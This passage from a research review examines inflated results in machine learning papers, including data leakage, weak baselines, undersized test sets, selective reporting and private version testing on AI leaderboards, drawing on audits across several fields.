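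The 45 tasks are not a fair sample of real problems either. Thirty are artificial, and ten of the others come from one set of handwritten digits. The most imbalanced task has 178 negatives per positive, compared with 577 in the fraud data. The results are good evidence that a conclusion from one dataset can fail on others, but weaker evidence of how much a correction will help on a new problem.

### The missing comparison with no resampling

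The simplest check on a resampling method is to train the same classifier without it. Intharah and colleagues found this comparison in 86% of the studies published before 2010 but in only 54% of those published since 2021. The periods contain 14 and 24 studies, which the reviewers picked largely for their influence, so the percentages describe prominent papers and are imprecise. Of the 69 studies that proposed a method, 68 reported that it was the best overall. (Weak baselines are a wider problem than resampling.)

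SMOTE mostly makes a classifier call more cases positive, so recall rises and specificity falls. Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no resampling on 106 datasets with six kinds of classifier, 636 combinations in all. SMOTE scored higher in 83.5% of the combinations on the G-mean, the square root of recall times specificity, which tends to rise when a classifier trades specificity for recall. It scored higher in 61.8% on F1, 49.7% on AUROC and 34.3% on AUPRC. With random forests and gradient boosting, tuning the threshold raised the G-mean more than SMOTE did.

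SMOTE has worked better with weaker classifiers. Intharah and colleagues cite Kovács's independent benchmark on 104 datasets, in which SMOTE raised the average AUROC of decision trees from 0.812 to 0.881. That benchmark did not include tuned thresholds or strong tree ensembles.

Resampling before the train-test split is still a common mistake. Intharah and colleagues drew a random sample of papers that apply resampling to a practical problem and obtained the full text of 110. Of these, 41 resampled only the training data, 46 resampled everything before the split, and 23 did not say. Weighting by the number of papers in each period gives an estimate that 37% of applications make the mistake, with a 95% interval of 26% to 48%. In 46 of the 110, the researchers calculated their results on resampled test data.

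### Leakage beyond resampling

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered 22 papers that documented errors across 17 fields and together identified 294 studies affected by leakage. They call this a lower bound because most of the reviewers read the papers but not the code. Later counts are higher.

They distinguish eight types of leakage. Resampling before the split is an example of one type, preprocessing the training and test data together. Others include having duplicates in both the training and test sets, using features that are proxies for the outcome, and training on data from after the test period. They also count an unrepresentative test set as leakage, so their total covers some of the selection problems described earlier.

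Kapoor and Narayanan re-analysed research on predicting civil wars, where several papers claimed that complex models far outperform logistic regression. They found twelve papers that tested predictions on separate data and shared complete code and data. Four of these contained errors, and they were the only four that claimed an advantage for complex models. None of the errors involved resampling. One team had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, two had wrongly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and one had used features that were proxies for the outcome.

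With the errors corrected, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUROC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. Leakage had raised the scores of both kinds of model, but especially the complex ones, as with the neural network on the Telco data. An error that affects every method in a comparison can therefore change which one appears best.

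The rarity of civil war also made it hard to measure performance precisely. One of the twelve papers had only 11 outbreaks in its test data. Its model had an AUROC of 0.85, but the 95% interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95, and its lead over the other models was not statistically significant.

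## When is a reported gain over earlier methods real?

The gains claimed in the civil war papers almost entirely disappeared once the leakage was corrected. Even without leakage, a claimed gain may not be real, either because the researchers compared their method with a weak one or because the gain is too small to measure with the test set.

### What a new method should have to beat

A baseline is whatever a paper compares its method with. Baselines form a kind of ladder, since beating some of them proves much more than beating others:

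| Baseline | What a gain over it shows |
|---|---|
| A no-skill rule | The classifier learns something from its input |
| A simple model, such as logistic regression | The extra complexity is worth having |
| The strongest earlier method, tuned with equal care | The new idea helps, and not only the tuning |
| For repeated measurements, each person's usual state | The classifier can tell one day from another, and not only one person from another |

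Many methods fail to beat a simple model. Yang and Wang (2026), in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, summarise a re-examination of 18 neural networks for recommending products. Seven could be reproduced with reasonable effort, and simple heuristics often beat six of those.

Methods need equal tuning because tuning can raise a score more than a new idea does. In Musayev's experiments, threshold tuning alone raised a random forest's F1 by 0.101 on average. A paper that tunes its own method's threshold but leaves the random forest's at 0.5 could report a gain of that size with no new idea. Yang and Wang also cite a re-evaluation of deep metric learning, which trains networks to judge how similar two images are. It found that several years of improvements were marginal at best under a corrected protocol. Leaving out the obvious competitor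 also inflates a gain, as in the resampling studies that never tried the classifier without resampling.

### A baseline for each person

Some studies use phone data to predict whether a person is stressed on a given day. Suppose half the people in such a study are stressed on 80% of days and the other half on 20%. Always guessing "stressed" is right 50% of the time, while guessing each person's usual state is right 80% of the time. A classifier can match that 80% just by using the phone's location data to identify its owner.

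Measures that correct for prevalence don't help here. Guessing each person's usual state gives a balanced accuracy of 80%, and using their usual rate of stress as the score gives an AUROC of 0.80 over all days. Each person's score never changes, so the AUROC within any one person is 0.5.

In *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017) trained a separate model for each person in two public datasets of phone locations and self-reported mood. They then calculated the "user lift", which is the error of always guessing a person's most common state minus the error of that person's model.

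| Task | Error of guessing the usual state | Error of the best model | User lift (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress, 15 students | 29.2% | 29.1% | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| Happiness, 31 people | 16.5% | 18.7% | −2.2 | 0.97 |
| Stress, 31 people | 25.2% | 23.4% | 1.8 | 0.24 |

The same models did much better than a rule that predicts the same state for everyone, so a paper that compared them only with that rule would have reported a success. DeMasi and colleagues reviewed similar studies and found that about 77% gave no personal baseline. In the studies that did, the algorithms often improved on it only slightly and sometimes did worse.

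Phones may still contain information about mood, since a real gain of one or two points could easily go undetected with 31 people. DeMasi and colleagues also note that patients with mood disorders may vary more from day to day than students do, which would make guessing the usual state less accurate.

### Two more cases out of fifty

Suppose an earlier method finds 40 of the 50 positives in a test set and a new one finds 42. Recall rises from 80% to 84%, but the 95% confidence interval around 80% runs from about 67% to 89%. Narrowing that interval to four points either way would take about 385 positives. Papers tend to state the size of the whole test set, which can hide how few positives it contains. For example, a test set of 5,000 cases at a prevalence of 1% has only 50 positives.

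Comparing two methods on the same cases is more sensitive than comparing two intervals, because only the cases where they disagree count. Two extra positives are still very weak evidence, because if each disagreement were a coin toss, both would favour the new method a quarter of the time. To pass the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, the new method would have to find at least six more of the 50 positives, for a recall of at least 92%, even if it missed none that the old one found.

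Trying several versions of the new method and reporting the best makes a gain from luck even more likely. If five versions all have a true recall of 80% and their errors are independent, the best recall measured on 50 positives will average about 86%.

### Claimed gains in medical imaging

Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, estimated how often luck could explain a claimed gain. They examined the 347 classification and segmentation papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference. Over 80% of these papers claimed to outperform earlier methods. Segmentation means outlining something in an image, such as a tumour, and its usual score, the Dice coefficient, measures how far the computed outline overlaps the true one.

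For each paper, they calculated the probability that the second-ranked method was really as good as the first or better. In classification, let *x*₁ be the number of test cases that only the first method got right and *x*₂ the number that only the second got right. Assuming nothing in advance about which method is better, the calculation reduces to

P(false claim) = P(*B* ≤ 0.5), where *B* follows a Beta(*x*₁ + 1, *x*₂ + 1) distribution

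In the recall example, this gives 12.5% if the new method found two extra positives and lost none, and 27% if it gained six and lost four. The net gain is two positives in both scenarios, but the methods disagree more often in the second, so chance could more easily produce a gain of that size.

Papers hardly ever publish *x*₁ and *x*₂. They can be calculated from the two accuracies and the share of cases that both methods got right, but papers don't publish that share either. Christodoulou and colleagues therefore estimated it by running five networks on 12 other imaging tasks, and used the median, 67%. With that share, if two methods have accuracies of 81% and 80% on 500 images, only the first is right on 70 images and only the second on 65, and the probability of a false claim is about 33%.

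| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed | 126 | 221 |
| Median test set (images) | 500 | 62 |
| Median gap between the top two methods | 0.01 (accuracy) | 0.01 (Dice) |
| Papers with a significance test | 13% | 10% |
| Papers with enough detail to calculate the probability | 43 | 131 |
| Share of these with a probability above 5% | 86% | 53% |
| Share of these with a probability above 30% | 58% | 25% |

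The expected share of false claims, which is different from the 86%, is high, at between 19% and 38% for classification and between 9% and 23% for segmentation. These ranges combine the last two rows with the fact that the probability of a claim being false can't exceed 50%, because the first method did score higher.

The segmentation figures are lower even though the test sets are smaller. Christodoulou and colleagues explain that a segmented image gives information on every pixel, whereas a classified image gives only one right or wrong answer.

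Few papers let readers directly judge the noise in the reported scores. More than half reported no uncertainty. Among those that did, 12% of the classification papers and 1% of the segmentation papers gave confidence intervals. Most of the rest gave standard deviations, but these usually described variation between training runs or between parts of the training data. Only five segmentation papers and no classification paper gave a standard deviation for an independent test set.

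The estimates depend on the borrowed 67%, though the conclusion held when Christodoulou and colleagues used lower and higher values. They also cover only a third of the classification papers, the ones that reported accuracies for at least two methods on a separate test set of known size. More of the reported gains may be real than the estimates suggest, since researchers usually build on the method they compare with and may have good reason to expect an improvement. But the calculation also assumes a clean test and doesn't allow for authors who tried many versions on the test set, so fewer of the gains may be real. Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that a test set needs at least eight times the median of 500 images to support a gain of 0.01 in accuracy.

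### Emotions, and a watermelon

Authors also choose which earlier results to put in their comparison tables. *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (Khan, Sweet and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 101 papers on DEAP, a dataset of EEG recordings of brain activity from 32 people who watched 40 music videos each and afterwards rated how they had felt. Classifiers have to predict from the recording whether a rating was high or low.

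Thirty-one of the papers tackled the same version of the task, and 21 of those included a table of earlier results. Only four of the 21 reported a result better than their own. Thirteen left out at least three better models that were already published. Khan and colleagues looked for omitted models only among the papers in their review, so they probably undercounted the omissions.

The omitted models were not necessarily better, though, because 88 of the 101 papers had at least one of four flaws in how they tested their classifiers:

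- In 58 papers, researchers cut each one-minute recording into pieces before splitting the data, as in two of the preterm birth studies.
- In 33, they tuned the classifier's settings on data that included the test set.
- In 27 of the 37 papers that reduced the number of features, they did so using the whole dataset. Only two clearly did it correctly.
- In 31, they picked the best model or feature set by its test score.

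Khan and colleagues judged this from the published descriptions, which were often vague, so some verdicts may be wrong. They also measured how much the flaws can affect results. They put an EEG cap on a watermelon, recorded it for over an hour, cut out 40 one-minute "trials" and gave them random labels. A classifier with settings tuned on the training data was 50.5% accurate, about chance level. When the settings were tuned on the test data as well, accuracy rose to 77.6%. On the real recordings, the same mistake raised accuracy from 62.5% to 84.4% when the task was to tell pleasant videos from unpleasant ones.

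Cutting recordings into pieces inflated accuracy even more when pieces of the same recording could appear in both the training and test sets. On DEAP, accuracy rose from about 53% for whole recordings to over 90% with six pieces per recording and nearly 100% with 60. It stayed at about 52% when all the pieces of a recording were in the same set.

A complete table of published DEAP scores would therefore have been fairer to the earlier authors, but it wouldn't have shown which method works best. That requires re-running the earlier methods on the same split. The published scores were also hard to interpret, because only 38 papers reported F1, precision, recall or specificity alongside accuracy. Seven papers reported results within two standard deviations of chance without mentioning it.

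### Faster than what?

Weak comparisons can produce false progress even in problems without classes. Partial differential equations describe how quantities such as pressure and velocity change over space and time, and engineers solve them numerically on a grid. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Researchers have trained neural networks on these solutions in the hope of getting answers faster, and many papers report success.

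McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, checked claims that machine learning solves equations related to fluid flow faster than conventional solvers. They had two rules for a fair comparison. The conventional solver must be efficient for that equation, and the two solvers must be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a conventional solver also gets faster when it is allowed to be less accurate. Of the 82 papers they found that compared speed with a conventional solver, 76 reported that machine learning was faster. Of those 76, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful, and 14 seemed fair. The fair comparisons tended to show smaller gains.

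They then re-ran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. In nine, the new baseline was at least 100 times as fast as the original one, and in seven it beat the neural network. The most cited paper in the review introduced the Fourier neural operator and reported that it was up to 1,000 times faster than a conventional solver. Against a more suitable solver at matched accuracy, the lead fell to a factor of seven, even though the solver ran on a laptop processor and the network on a graphics chip. DeepONet, another well-known network, had been 24 times as fast as its original baseline but took ten times as long as the stronger one.

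Negative results were also scarce. McGreivy and Hakim compared the 76 winning papers with 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, a popular approach that is generally much slower than conventional solvers. The abstract mentioned relative speed or computing requirements in 61 of the winning papers but only five of the others. Researchers in both groups had run conventional solvers and could have reported the comparison. McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence of reporting bias rather than proof.

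McGreivy and Hakim also emailed each rated paper's authors. They received 15 replies, covering 23 papers. Seven agreed with the ratings, six disagreed and two added information, and McGreivy and Hakim changed six ratings and one re-run result. Deciding which solver counts as efficient takes judgement, so another pair of experts might have reached a somewhat different count than 60, but it would have to be very different to change the conclusion about the literature as a whole.

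### Later checks

McGreivy and Hakim's re-runs mostly involved equations in one or two dimensions on simple shapes, where conventional solvers may be hardest to beat. *Breakeven complexity* (Zhang, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) found that neural solvers become more cost-effective as problems get harder.

Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, also found real gains when they compared neural operators with well-chosen conventional solvers on flow through porous rock, turbulent two-dimensional flow and the air pressure on cars. In all three problems, the networks were substantially faster when moderate accuracy was enough, but the conventional solvers did better when high accuracy was needed. The comparison favoured the networks because Huang and Stuart deliberately left out the computation needed to produce training data and train the networks.

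Generating data and training a network can take up most of the total computing time. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the Fourier neural operator paper, where one solution took 0.005 seconds with the network and 2.2 seconds with the conventional solver, a factor of 440. Generating the data and training the network took about 12 hours. For the 30,000 solutions that the paper's application needed, the network therefore took about 12 hours in total and the solver about 18, a factor of 1.5. Below roughly 20,000 solutions, the network would have been slower.

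McGreivy and Hakim could not say whether the problem extends beyond fluids. Yang and Wang looked at topology optimization, which works out where to put material so that a part is as stiff as possible for its weight. They re-ran one network that designs parts and changed one thing at a time:

| Comparison, on a 256 × 256 grid | Speed-up of the network |
|---|---|
| Published times | 134× |
| Both original programs on the same computer | 78.6× |
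| Efficient version of the same conventional algorithm | 18.6× |
| Conventional algorithm stopped once its design is as stiff as the network's | 3.5× |

The last row is the best case for the conventional algorithm, because Yang and Wang picked the stopping point after seeing the runs. When the designs had to be equally stiff, a second network was slower than the conventional program on all six two-dimensional problems. Of six other published methods, two kept their advantage, one kept part of it, one lost it, and two could not be compared.

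Even a fair comparison between two networks can depend on who chose the test problems. Huang, Wang and colleagues collected published results for the Fourier neural operator and U-Net, a standard network for images. The Fourier neural operator had the lower error on all eleven tasks in one benchmark, 43% of the tasks in a second and 20% in a third.

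## How common are these practices, and why do they persist?

Researchers estimate how common these practices are by auditing a sample of papers against a checklist. The estimate depends on how they chose the papers and how strict the checklist is. Re-running a published experiment can expose an inflated score, but it can't show how many other papers have the same fault. An audit shows what a paper's authors did, but their reasons mostly have to be inferred.

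### Accuracy at three conferences

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the measures used in 2,610 papers from the 2024 ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health) conferences. Among papers with a binary classifier, which sorts cases into two classes, 55.8% at ICML and 61.3% at FAccT reported accuracy, compared with 33.6% at CHIL. The most common measure at CHIL was AUROC, reported in 78.8% of papers. AUPRC appeared in 27.7% of papers at CHIL, 8.7% at ICML and 2.9% at FAccT.

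The language model Claude 3.5 Haiku read the papers and recorded the measures they reported. A stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, re-read the papers in which Haiku had found a binary classifier and got similar results. Because it saw only those papers, it could not find any that Haiku had missed. People checked only a handful of papers and found the records of accuracy, AUROC and AUPRC reliable, though precision and recall were sometimes a judgement call. The models chose from a fixed list of measures that left out MCC and balanced accuracy, so the survey can't show how many papers reported those.

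The percentages are an upper limit on how often accuracy misled readers in these papers, because some test sets must have been balanced and some authors will have reported other measures besides accuracy.

### 101 papers on software defects

Researchers in software defect prediction train classifiers to find the parts of a program that are likely to contain bugs. These parts are nearly always a minority, so the class mix matters. Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026), in *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, put the papers from each year from 2019 to 2023 in random order and read until they had about 20 relevant ones per year. This gave them 101 papers, out of an estimated 1,585 in the database they searched. Two team members read each paper and checked it for nine issues.

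| Issue | Papers affected, out of 101 |
|---|---|
| Problematic measure, such as accuracy or F1 | 68 |
| Average result only, with no measure of spread | 59 |
| No benchmark against guessing | 43 |
| No clear test on unseen data | 31 |
| Many significance tests without correction | 18 |
| No link to the code | 82 |
| Paper behind a paywall | 50 |
| Too little detail to reproduce the experiment | 42 |
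| No exact link to the data | 34 |

The papers had 427 issues in total, with a median of four per paper, and only one paper had none. The total makes the scores look worse than they are, because 208 of the issues concern openness and reporting, such as paywalls, which don't make a result wrong. The figure of 68 also depends on a strict view of F1. Destefanis and colleagues count the metric, which 61 of the papers used, as problematic unless the paper warned readers about it, though a reader who knows the prevalence can work out the no-skill F1.

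The third row is more serious. Of the 97 papers with classifiers, 58 reported AUROC or MCC, whose no-skill scores are always 0.5 and 0. The other 39, or 40% (95% interval about 30% to 50%), reported no such measure. The 43 in the table may also include the four papers that predicted numbers rather than classes. Destefanis and colleagues write "almost half" in their discussion. They cite an earlier review that shows why this matters, in which 16 of 33 studies contained at least one result worse than random guessing.

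The problem in the fourth row may be even worse. In 24 papers the researchers apparently tested the classifier on its training data, and in seven more the auditors couldn't tell whether they had.

### Ten pitfalls in computer security

The best-known audit in this area is still an older one, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020). It examined 30 papers from the previous ten years of the four leading security conferences for ten pitfalls, including unrepresentative samples, use of test information in training, and measures unsuited to the task. Two reviewers judged each paper independently, and their ratings largely agreed even before they resolved their differences. When in doubt, they decided in the paper's favor.

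Arp and colleagues audited 30 security papers that used machine learning, and every paper had at least three of the pitfalls, at least in part. Unrepresentative samples affected 90% of the papers, use of information unavailable in practice affected 73%, and unsuitable performance measures affected more than half. The papers discussed the pitfall in only 22% of the cases. Arp and colleagues picked the papers as representative examples rather than at random, so the percentages don't carry over to security research as a whole.

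These audits used different checklists, so their results can't be averaged into one rate. Intharah and colleagues looked only for resampling before the split and estimated that over a third of applications do it, while Khan and colleagues looked for four flaws and found at least one in most EEG papers. An audit that used a list of ten pitfalls, some of them broad, found at least one in every paper. The faults were common in all the audits, but the audits don't show how many of the papers reached a wrong conclusion.

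### Rewards for the highest score

The most common explanation is that researchers gain by beating earlier methods. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, invoke Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper in favour of publishing negative results, describe how this might happen in peer review. Conferences ask reviewers to judge novelty, significance and soundness, which are hard to gauge, and a higher score is an easy substitute. They have a stake in the argument, since they admit that some of their own papers were rejected for lack of competitive results.

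These explanations rest on reasoning about motives rather than measurement, but Destefanis and colleagues have some data on whether careful work is rewarded. A paper's citations per year were only weakly related to its number of issues (a rank correlation of −0.21) and to its reproducibility (0.24). If citations are a reward, researchers in this field gained little by working carefully. But half of the papers got 1.2 citations a year or fewer, which is too few to show much.

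Varoquaux and Cheplygina also studied eight medical imaging contests on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the model with the highest score. Kaggle scores entries on a public test set during the contest and on a private one at the end. In five of the contests, the typical difference between an entry's public and private scores was larger than the gap between the winner and an entry at the edge of the top 10%. In a sixth, scores fell by more than that gap on the private set. In the other two, the winner's lead was larger than the noise. The contestants couldn't see the private test set, so luck could decide the ranking without any misconduct.

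There is a reasonable case for tolerating some of these practices. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt report an objection from readers of their drafts that a fast, noisy process may produce more progress than a slow, clean one. One of the papers that started the boom in neural networks combined several techniques without testing each separately, and some later turned out to be unnecessary. But its results were so strong, and its experiments took so much computation, that waiting for those tests might not have been worthwhile. Lipton and Steinhardt reply that most good practice takes only a few extra days. The objection is even weaker for class imbalance, since calculating a no-skill rule's score takes a minute.

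### Results that nobody publishes

Suppose 20 teams each try a different new method, none of the methods is better than the existing one, and each team has a 5% chance of seeing a significant gain by luck. The chance that at least one team sees a gain is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If only that team publishes, readers see one success and no failures, although all 20 teams worked honestly. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) points out that this "file drawer problem" can distort a whole field even if every paper in it is flawless.

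Varoquaux and Cheplygina cite a review of the 410 most downloaded papers of the ACM, a large computing society. Among those that used significance tests, 97% had a result with a p-value below 0.05, and Varoquaux and Cheplygina find it highly unlikely that so few hypotheses had failed. The evidence is weaker than it looks because only 15% of the 410 papers, about 60, used such tests. A paper also needs only one significant result to count, and ten tests on pure noise have a 40% chance of producing at least one.

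Varoquaux and Cheplygina compiled 478 studies on diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and found that those with more patients tended to report lower accuracy. Selective publication would produce this pattern, because chance affects the results of small studies more, and those that score high by luck are more likely to be published. But the larger studies also had more varied patients, closer to those in a clinic, which makes diagnosis harder. Both may contribute, and the pattern alone isn't enough to separate their effects.

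Karl and colleagues argue that reviewers should accept more papers whose new method failed to win. A method may fail because its inventors tuned it badly or made a programming error, but they point out that a win can equally come from lucky settings or a convenient choice of datasets, so reviewers need to examine the experiment either way. That seems right, but it is more work for reviewers than checking whether the new method scored highest.

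### Keeping the same measure for comparison

A researcher who drops accuracy or F1 can no longer compare results with earlier papers that reported nothing else. This would keep a poor measure in use even if everyone in the field knew its faults.

The gap between conferences in the survey by Flores and colleagues supports this idea. Health researchers and general machine learning researchers both build binary classifiers, yet in the same year researchers favoured AUROC at the health conference, CHIL, and accuracy at the others. Researchers also favoured accuracy in classification papers at the imaging conference MICCAI in 2023. Flores and colleagues attribute the CHIL figure to medicine's long tradition of using ranking measures. Differences in the tasks could also explain some of the gap, since diseases are usually rare.

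Habit also affects the choice of baselines. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a 2009 study of search engines, which found that papers kept comparing their methods with the same weak baselines, so a long series of improvements produced little overall progress.

Researchers may keep an old measure so that they can compare their results with earlier ones, but this does not explain why they don't add a better measure. The median paper in the defect-prediction audit reported three measures, so there was room for another, yet only 17 of the 97 papers with classifiers reported MCC. The auditors did not ask researchers why they chose their measures, so comparability remains a plausible guess.

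### Reviewers who do not ask

Lipton and Steinhardt speculate that the field grew faster than its supply of experienced reviewers. They add that conference review usually has a single round, so a reviewer who rejects a paper with strong results can't be sure that the authors will fix its flaws before submitting it elsewhere. The reviewer may decide that accepting the flawed paper is the best option. Lipton recalls that early in his doctorate an experienced colleague, describing how reviewers behave without praising the system, advised him to put more equations in a paper.

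Destefanis and colleagues compared papers in journals, which allow several rounds of review, with conference papers. Journal papers had slightly fewer issues (a median of four against five) and scored higher on reproducibility. But the difference in issues disappeared when the researchers counted only design issues, such as unsuitable measures and missing tests on unseen data. This may be because reviewers ask authors to explain their experiments more fully but seldom ask them to change the experiments. Longer page limits could also explain the pattern.

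Some papers seem to have had no careful readers. Two of the 101 used phrases such as "novel insects" for new bugs, starting in their opening lines. Such phrases usually come from software that disguises copied text. Other papers had cited both, and Destefanis and colleagues wrote to the authors, editors and publishers to recommend retraction, without success.

Reviewers seem no stricter about newer kinds of experiment. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) audits papers that compare AI systems by having a language model grade the answers. Of the 312 papers that a language model successfully coded for the audit, 227 reported such a comparison. Where the question applied, only about 20% described any replication and 46% gave any measure of uncertainty. The audit also recovered 17 claimed gains on MT-Bench, an 80-question benchmark, and none was larger than the smallest difference the benchmark can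 reliably detect. The gains may be real, but the published experiments couldn't establish that. A hand check agreed with the automatic coding about 88% of the time, so the percentages could be off by several points.

### Lack of awareness

Unusually, Arp and colleagues asked the researchers themselves. They wrote to 135 researchers who had co-written the 30 security papers and got 49 replies, covering 13 of the papers. All 49 agreed that their own paper might suffer from at least one pitfall, and they named 2.77 on average. For security research in general, 77% agreed that researchers often ignore the base rate, and 69% that unsuitable measures are common. Arp and colleagues conclude that security researchers are not sufficiently aware of the pitfalls.

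In their own experiment on Android malware, they found, like Chow and colleagues, that the Drebin detector had partly learned to recognise the market an app came from. When they took the malicious apps from Google Play, where the harmless ones came from, instead of from Chinese markets, recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, but accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. A researcher who had mixed the sources in good faith and looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

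But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, since 62% of the same 49 authors thought that unsuitable measures are easy to avoid. The replies may not be typical, because about two thirds of those asked didn't answer. Nearly all who did had already read the paper listing the pitfalls, so their answers don't show what they knew when they designed their experiments.

These practices can also persist after researchers know about them. Gilbert explained the fault in Finley's accuracy in 1884. Lipton and Steinhardt take several of their examples of bad practice from their own papers, and they expect to repeat the mistakes. In defect prediction, researchers had criticized accuracy and F1 for years, but Destefanis and colleagues found no improvement between 2019 and 2023.

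### Choosing after seeing the results

The typical paper in their sample tested five classifiers on ten datasets with three measures, which gives 150 results to choose from. Suppose a new method is exactly as good as its main rival, so each dataset is a coin toss. The new method then has a 95% chance of winning on at least three of the ten datasets, which is enough to fill a results table. Researchers who report only those three would appear to have a consistent winner.

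Real methods often perform similarly enough for this to matter. Varoquaux and Cheplygina cite a comparison of 179 classifiers on 121 datasets that found no significant difference between the best ones. Leech and colleagues list many other choices that researchers can make to suit a result. They cite a pre-2025 test in which the same language model scored about 30% lower under one evaluation program than under two others because of tiny differences in question formatting. In another example, choosing the best of 10,000 random starting points raised a score on the ImageNet photographs by 1.82%.

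Leech and colleagues say their catalogue shows that such practices exist, not how common they are. A paper usually contains no trace of the runs its authors left out, so auditors can count only the cases that authors describe themselves, such as the 31 EEG papers whose authors picked their best model or feature set by its test score. That count is probably too low, since researchers who knew this was wrong would be less likely to report it.

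### Leaderboards and the models left off them

Public leaderboards are an exception, because someone other than the developer keeps the records. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type a question, compare anonymous answers from two AI models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these contests held between January 2024 and April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. They found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

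The resulting bias grows with the noise in the scores. If 27 versions are equally good, the highest score will be about two standard errors above their true level on average. With a hypothetical standard error of 10 points, the chosen version would gain about 20 points by luck. The gain would disappear if the Arena discarded those votes and scored the chosen version afresh. Versions also differ in real quality, and choosing the best one is ordinary product development. The ranking becomes misleading when some developers can test many versions and others only one.

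Private testing also gave the large companies more Arena data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about 20% of all Arena data through their models, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Developers with more Arena data can therefore fit their models to the kinds of questions Arena visitors ask, so a higher rank does not necessarily mean a model is better for other users.

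Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that the Arena showed their own model less often than others. They accept that private testing has valid uses, such as trying out an unreleased model anonymously. Their interest in the outcome is a reason to check their interpretation, though the number of private versions is a simple count that needs little interpretation.

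*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who told an interviewer that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Such testimony about intent is rare, and this is one former insider's account of one release. The same paper reports that OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and kept this quiet until it announced its o3 model in late 2024. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the questions. The arrangement was a conflict of interest, but it is not evidence that OpenAI broke its promise.

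Developers can also choose which benchmarks to report. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) counts the benchmarks in the main results tables for four recent models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Seven benchmarks of coding and agentic work appeared 20 times out of a possible 28, while seven that test whether a model can use information anywhere in a very long text never appeared. The developers may have been hiding weak results, or they may have reported what customers and competitors care about. The count can't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't include the missing scores.

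*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for the effect of such choices and found no statistically significant effect. It places models and benchmarks on a common scale of capability and difficulty, then compares capability estimates from nine benchmarks that leading developers had reported at least once with estimates from ten that they had not. If developers were training for the benchmarks they report, or reporting only flattering ones, their models should look stronger on the nine they had reported.

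This is some reassurance that reported scores reflect general ability, but with 19 benchmarks the test could miss a modest effect. It also can't detect selection within a single benchmark, such as publishing the best of 27 versions. A benchmark counts among the nine if a developer reported it even once, whether or not anyone optimised for it.

### Honest error or incentives?

Leech and colleagues judged that 26 of their 44 practices could plausibly be accidental, such as having near-identical examples in the training and test data, and that 18 could not, such as trying different subsets of a benchmark until one's own method wins. These judgements are about types of practice, not people, and some seem harsh. They class reporting a single run without error bars as never accidental, but more than half of the medical imaging papers that Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed reported no uncertainty.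 Habit explains that at least as well as a decision to conceal something.

There is good evidence that many errors are honest. The four faulty civil war papers that Kapoor and Narayanan re-analysed were published with complete code and data, which is how the errors came to light. Researchers who knew about the leakage would be unlikely to release the material that exposed it. The security researchers who responded to Arp and colleagues were also willing to admit faults in their own work.

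However, incentives can select for inflated scores even if every researcher is honest. A researcher whose classifier gets an AUROC of 0.55 will look for a bug, but one whose classifier gets 0.95 is more likely to start writing the paper. Errors that lower a score are therefore more likely to be corrected before publication than errors that raise it. Varoquaux and Cheplygina describe a similar process, "overfitting by observer", in which a researcher keeps adjusting a method while watching its score on held-out data.

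The research on preterm birth, where the few sound studies had modest scores, looks like a product of this process. But selection isn't equally strong everywhere. Eight of the twelve civil war papers claimed no advantage for complex models and were still published.

A score is equally inflated whatever the motive, but the motive matters for deciding what would help. If most errors come from ignorance, better teaching and checklists should reduce them. If journals and conferences favour inflated results, warnings will do little while those results keep winning acceptance. The lack of improvement in defect prediction and the rising share of resampling studies whose authors tuned their methods on the evaluation data suggest that warnings alone are not enough, although five years may be too short for good practice to spread.

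An experiment with two-round review could separate the two explanations. Karl and colleagues propose that reviewers first judge a paper's idea and experimental design without seeing the results, and look at the results only in a second round. If far fewer of the papers accepted in the first round reported a winning method than of those accepted under ordinary review, that would be direct evidence that ordinary review selects for high scores.

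## What can a reader check from the published figures alone?

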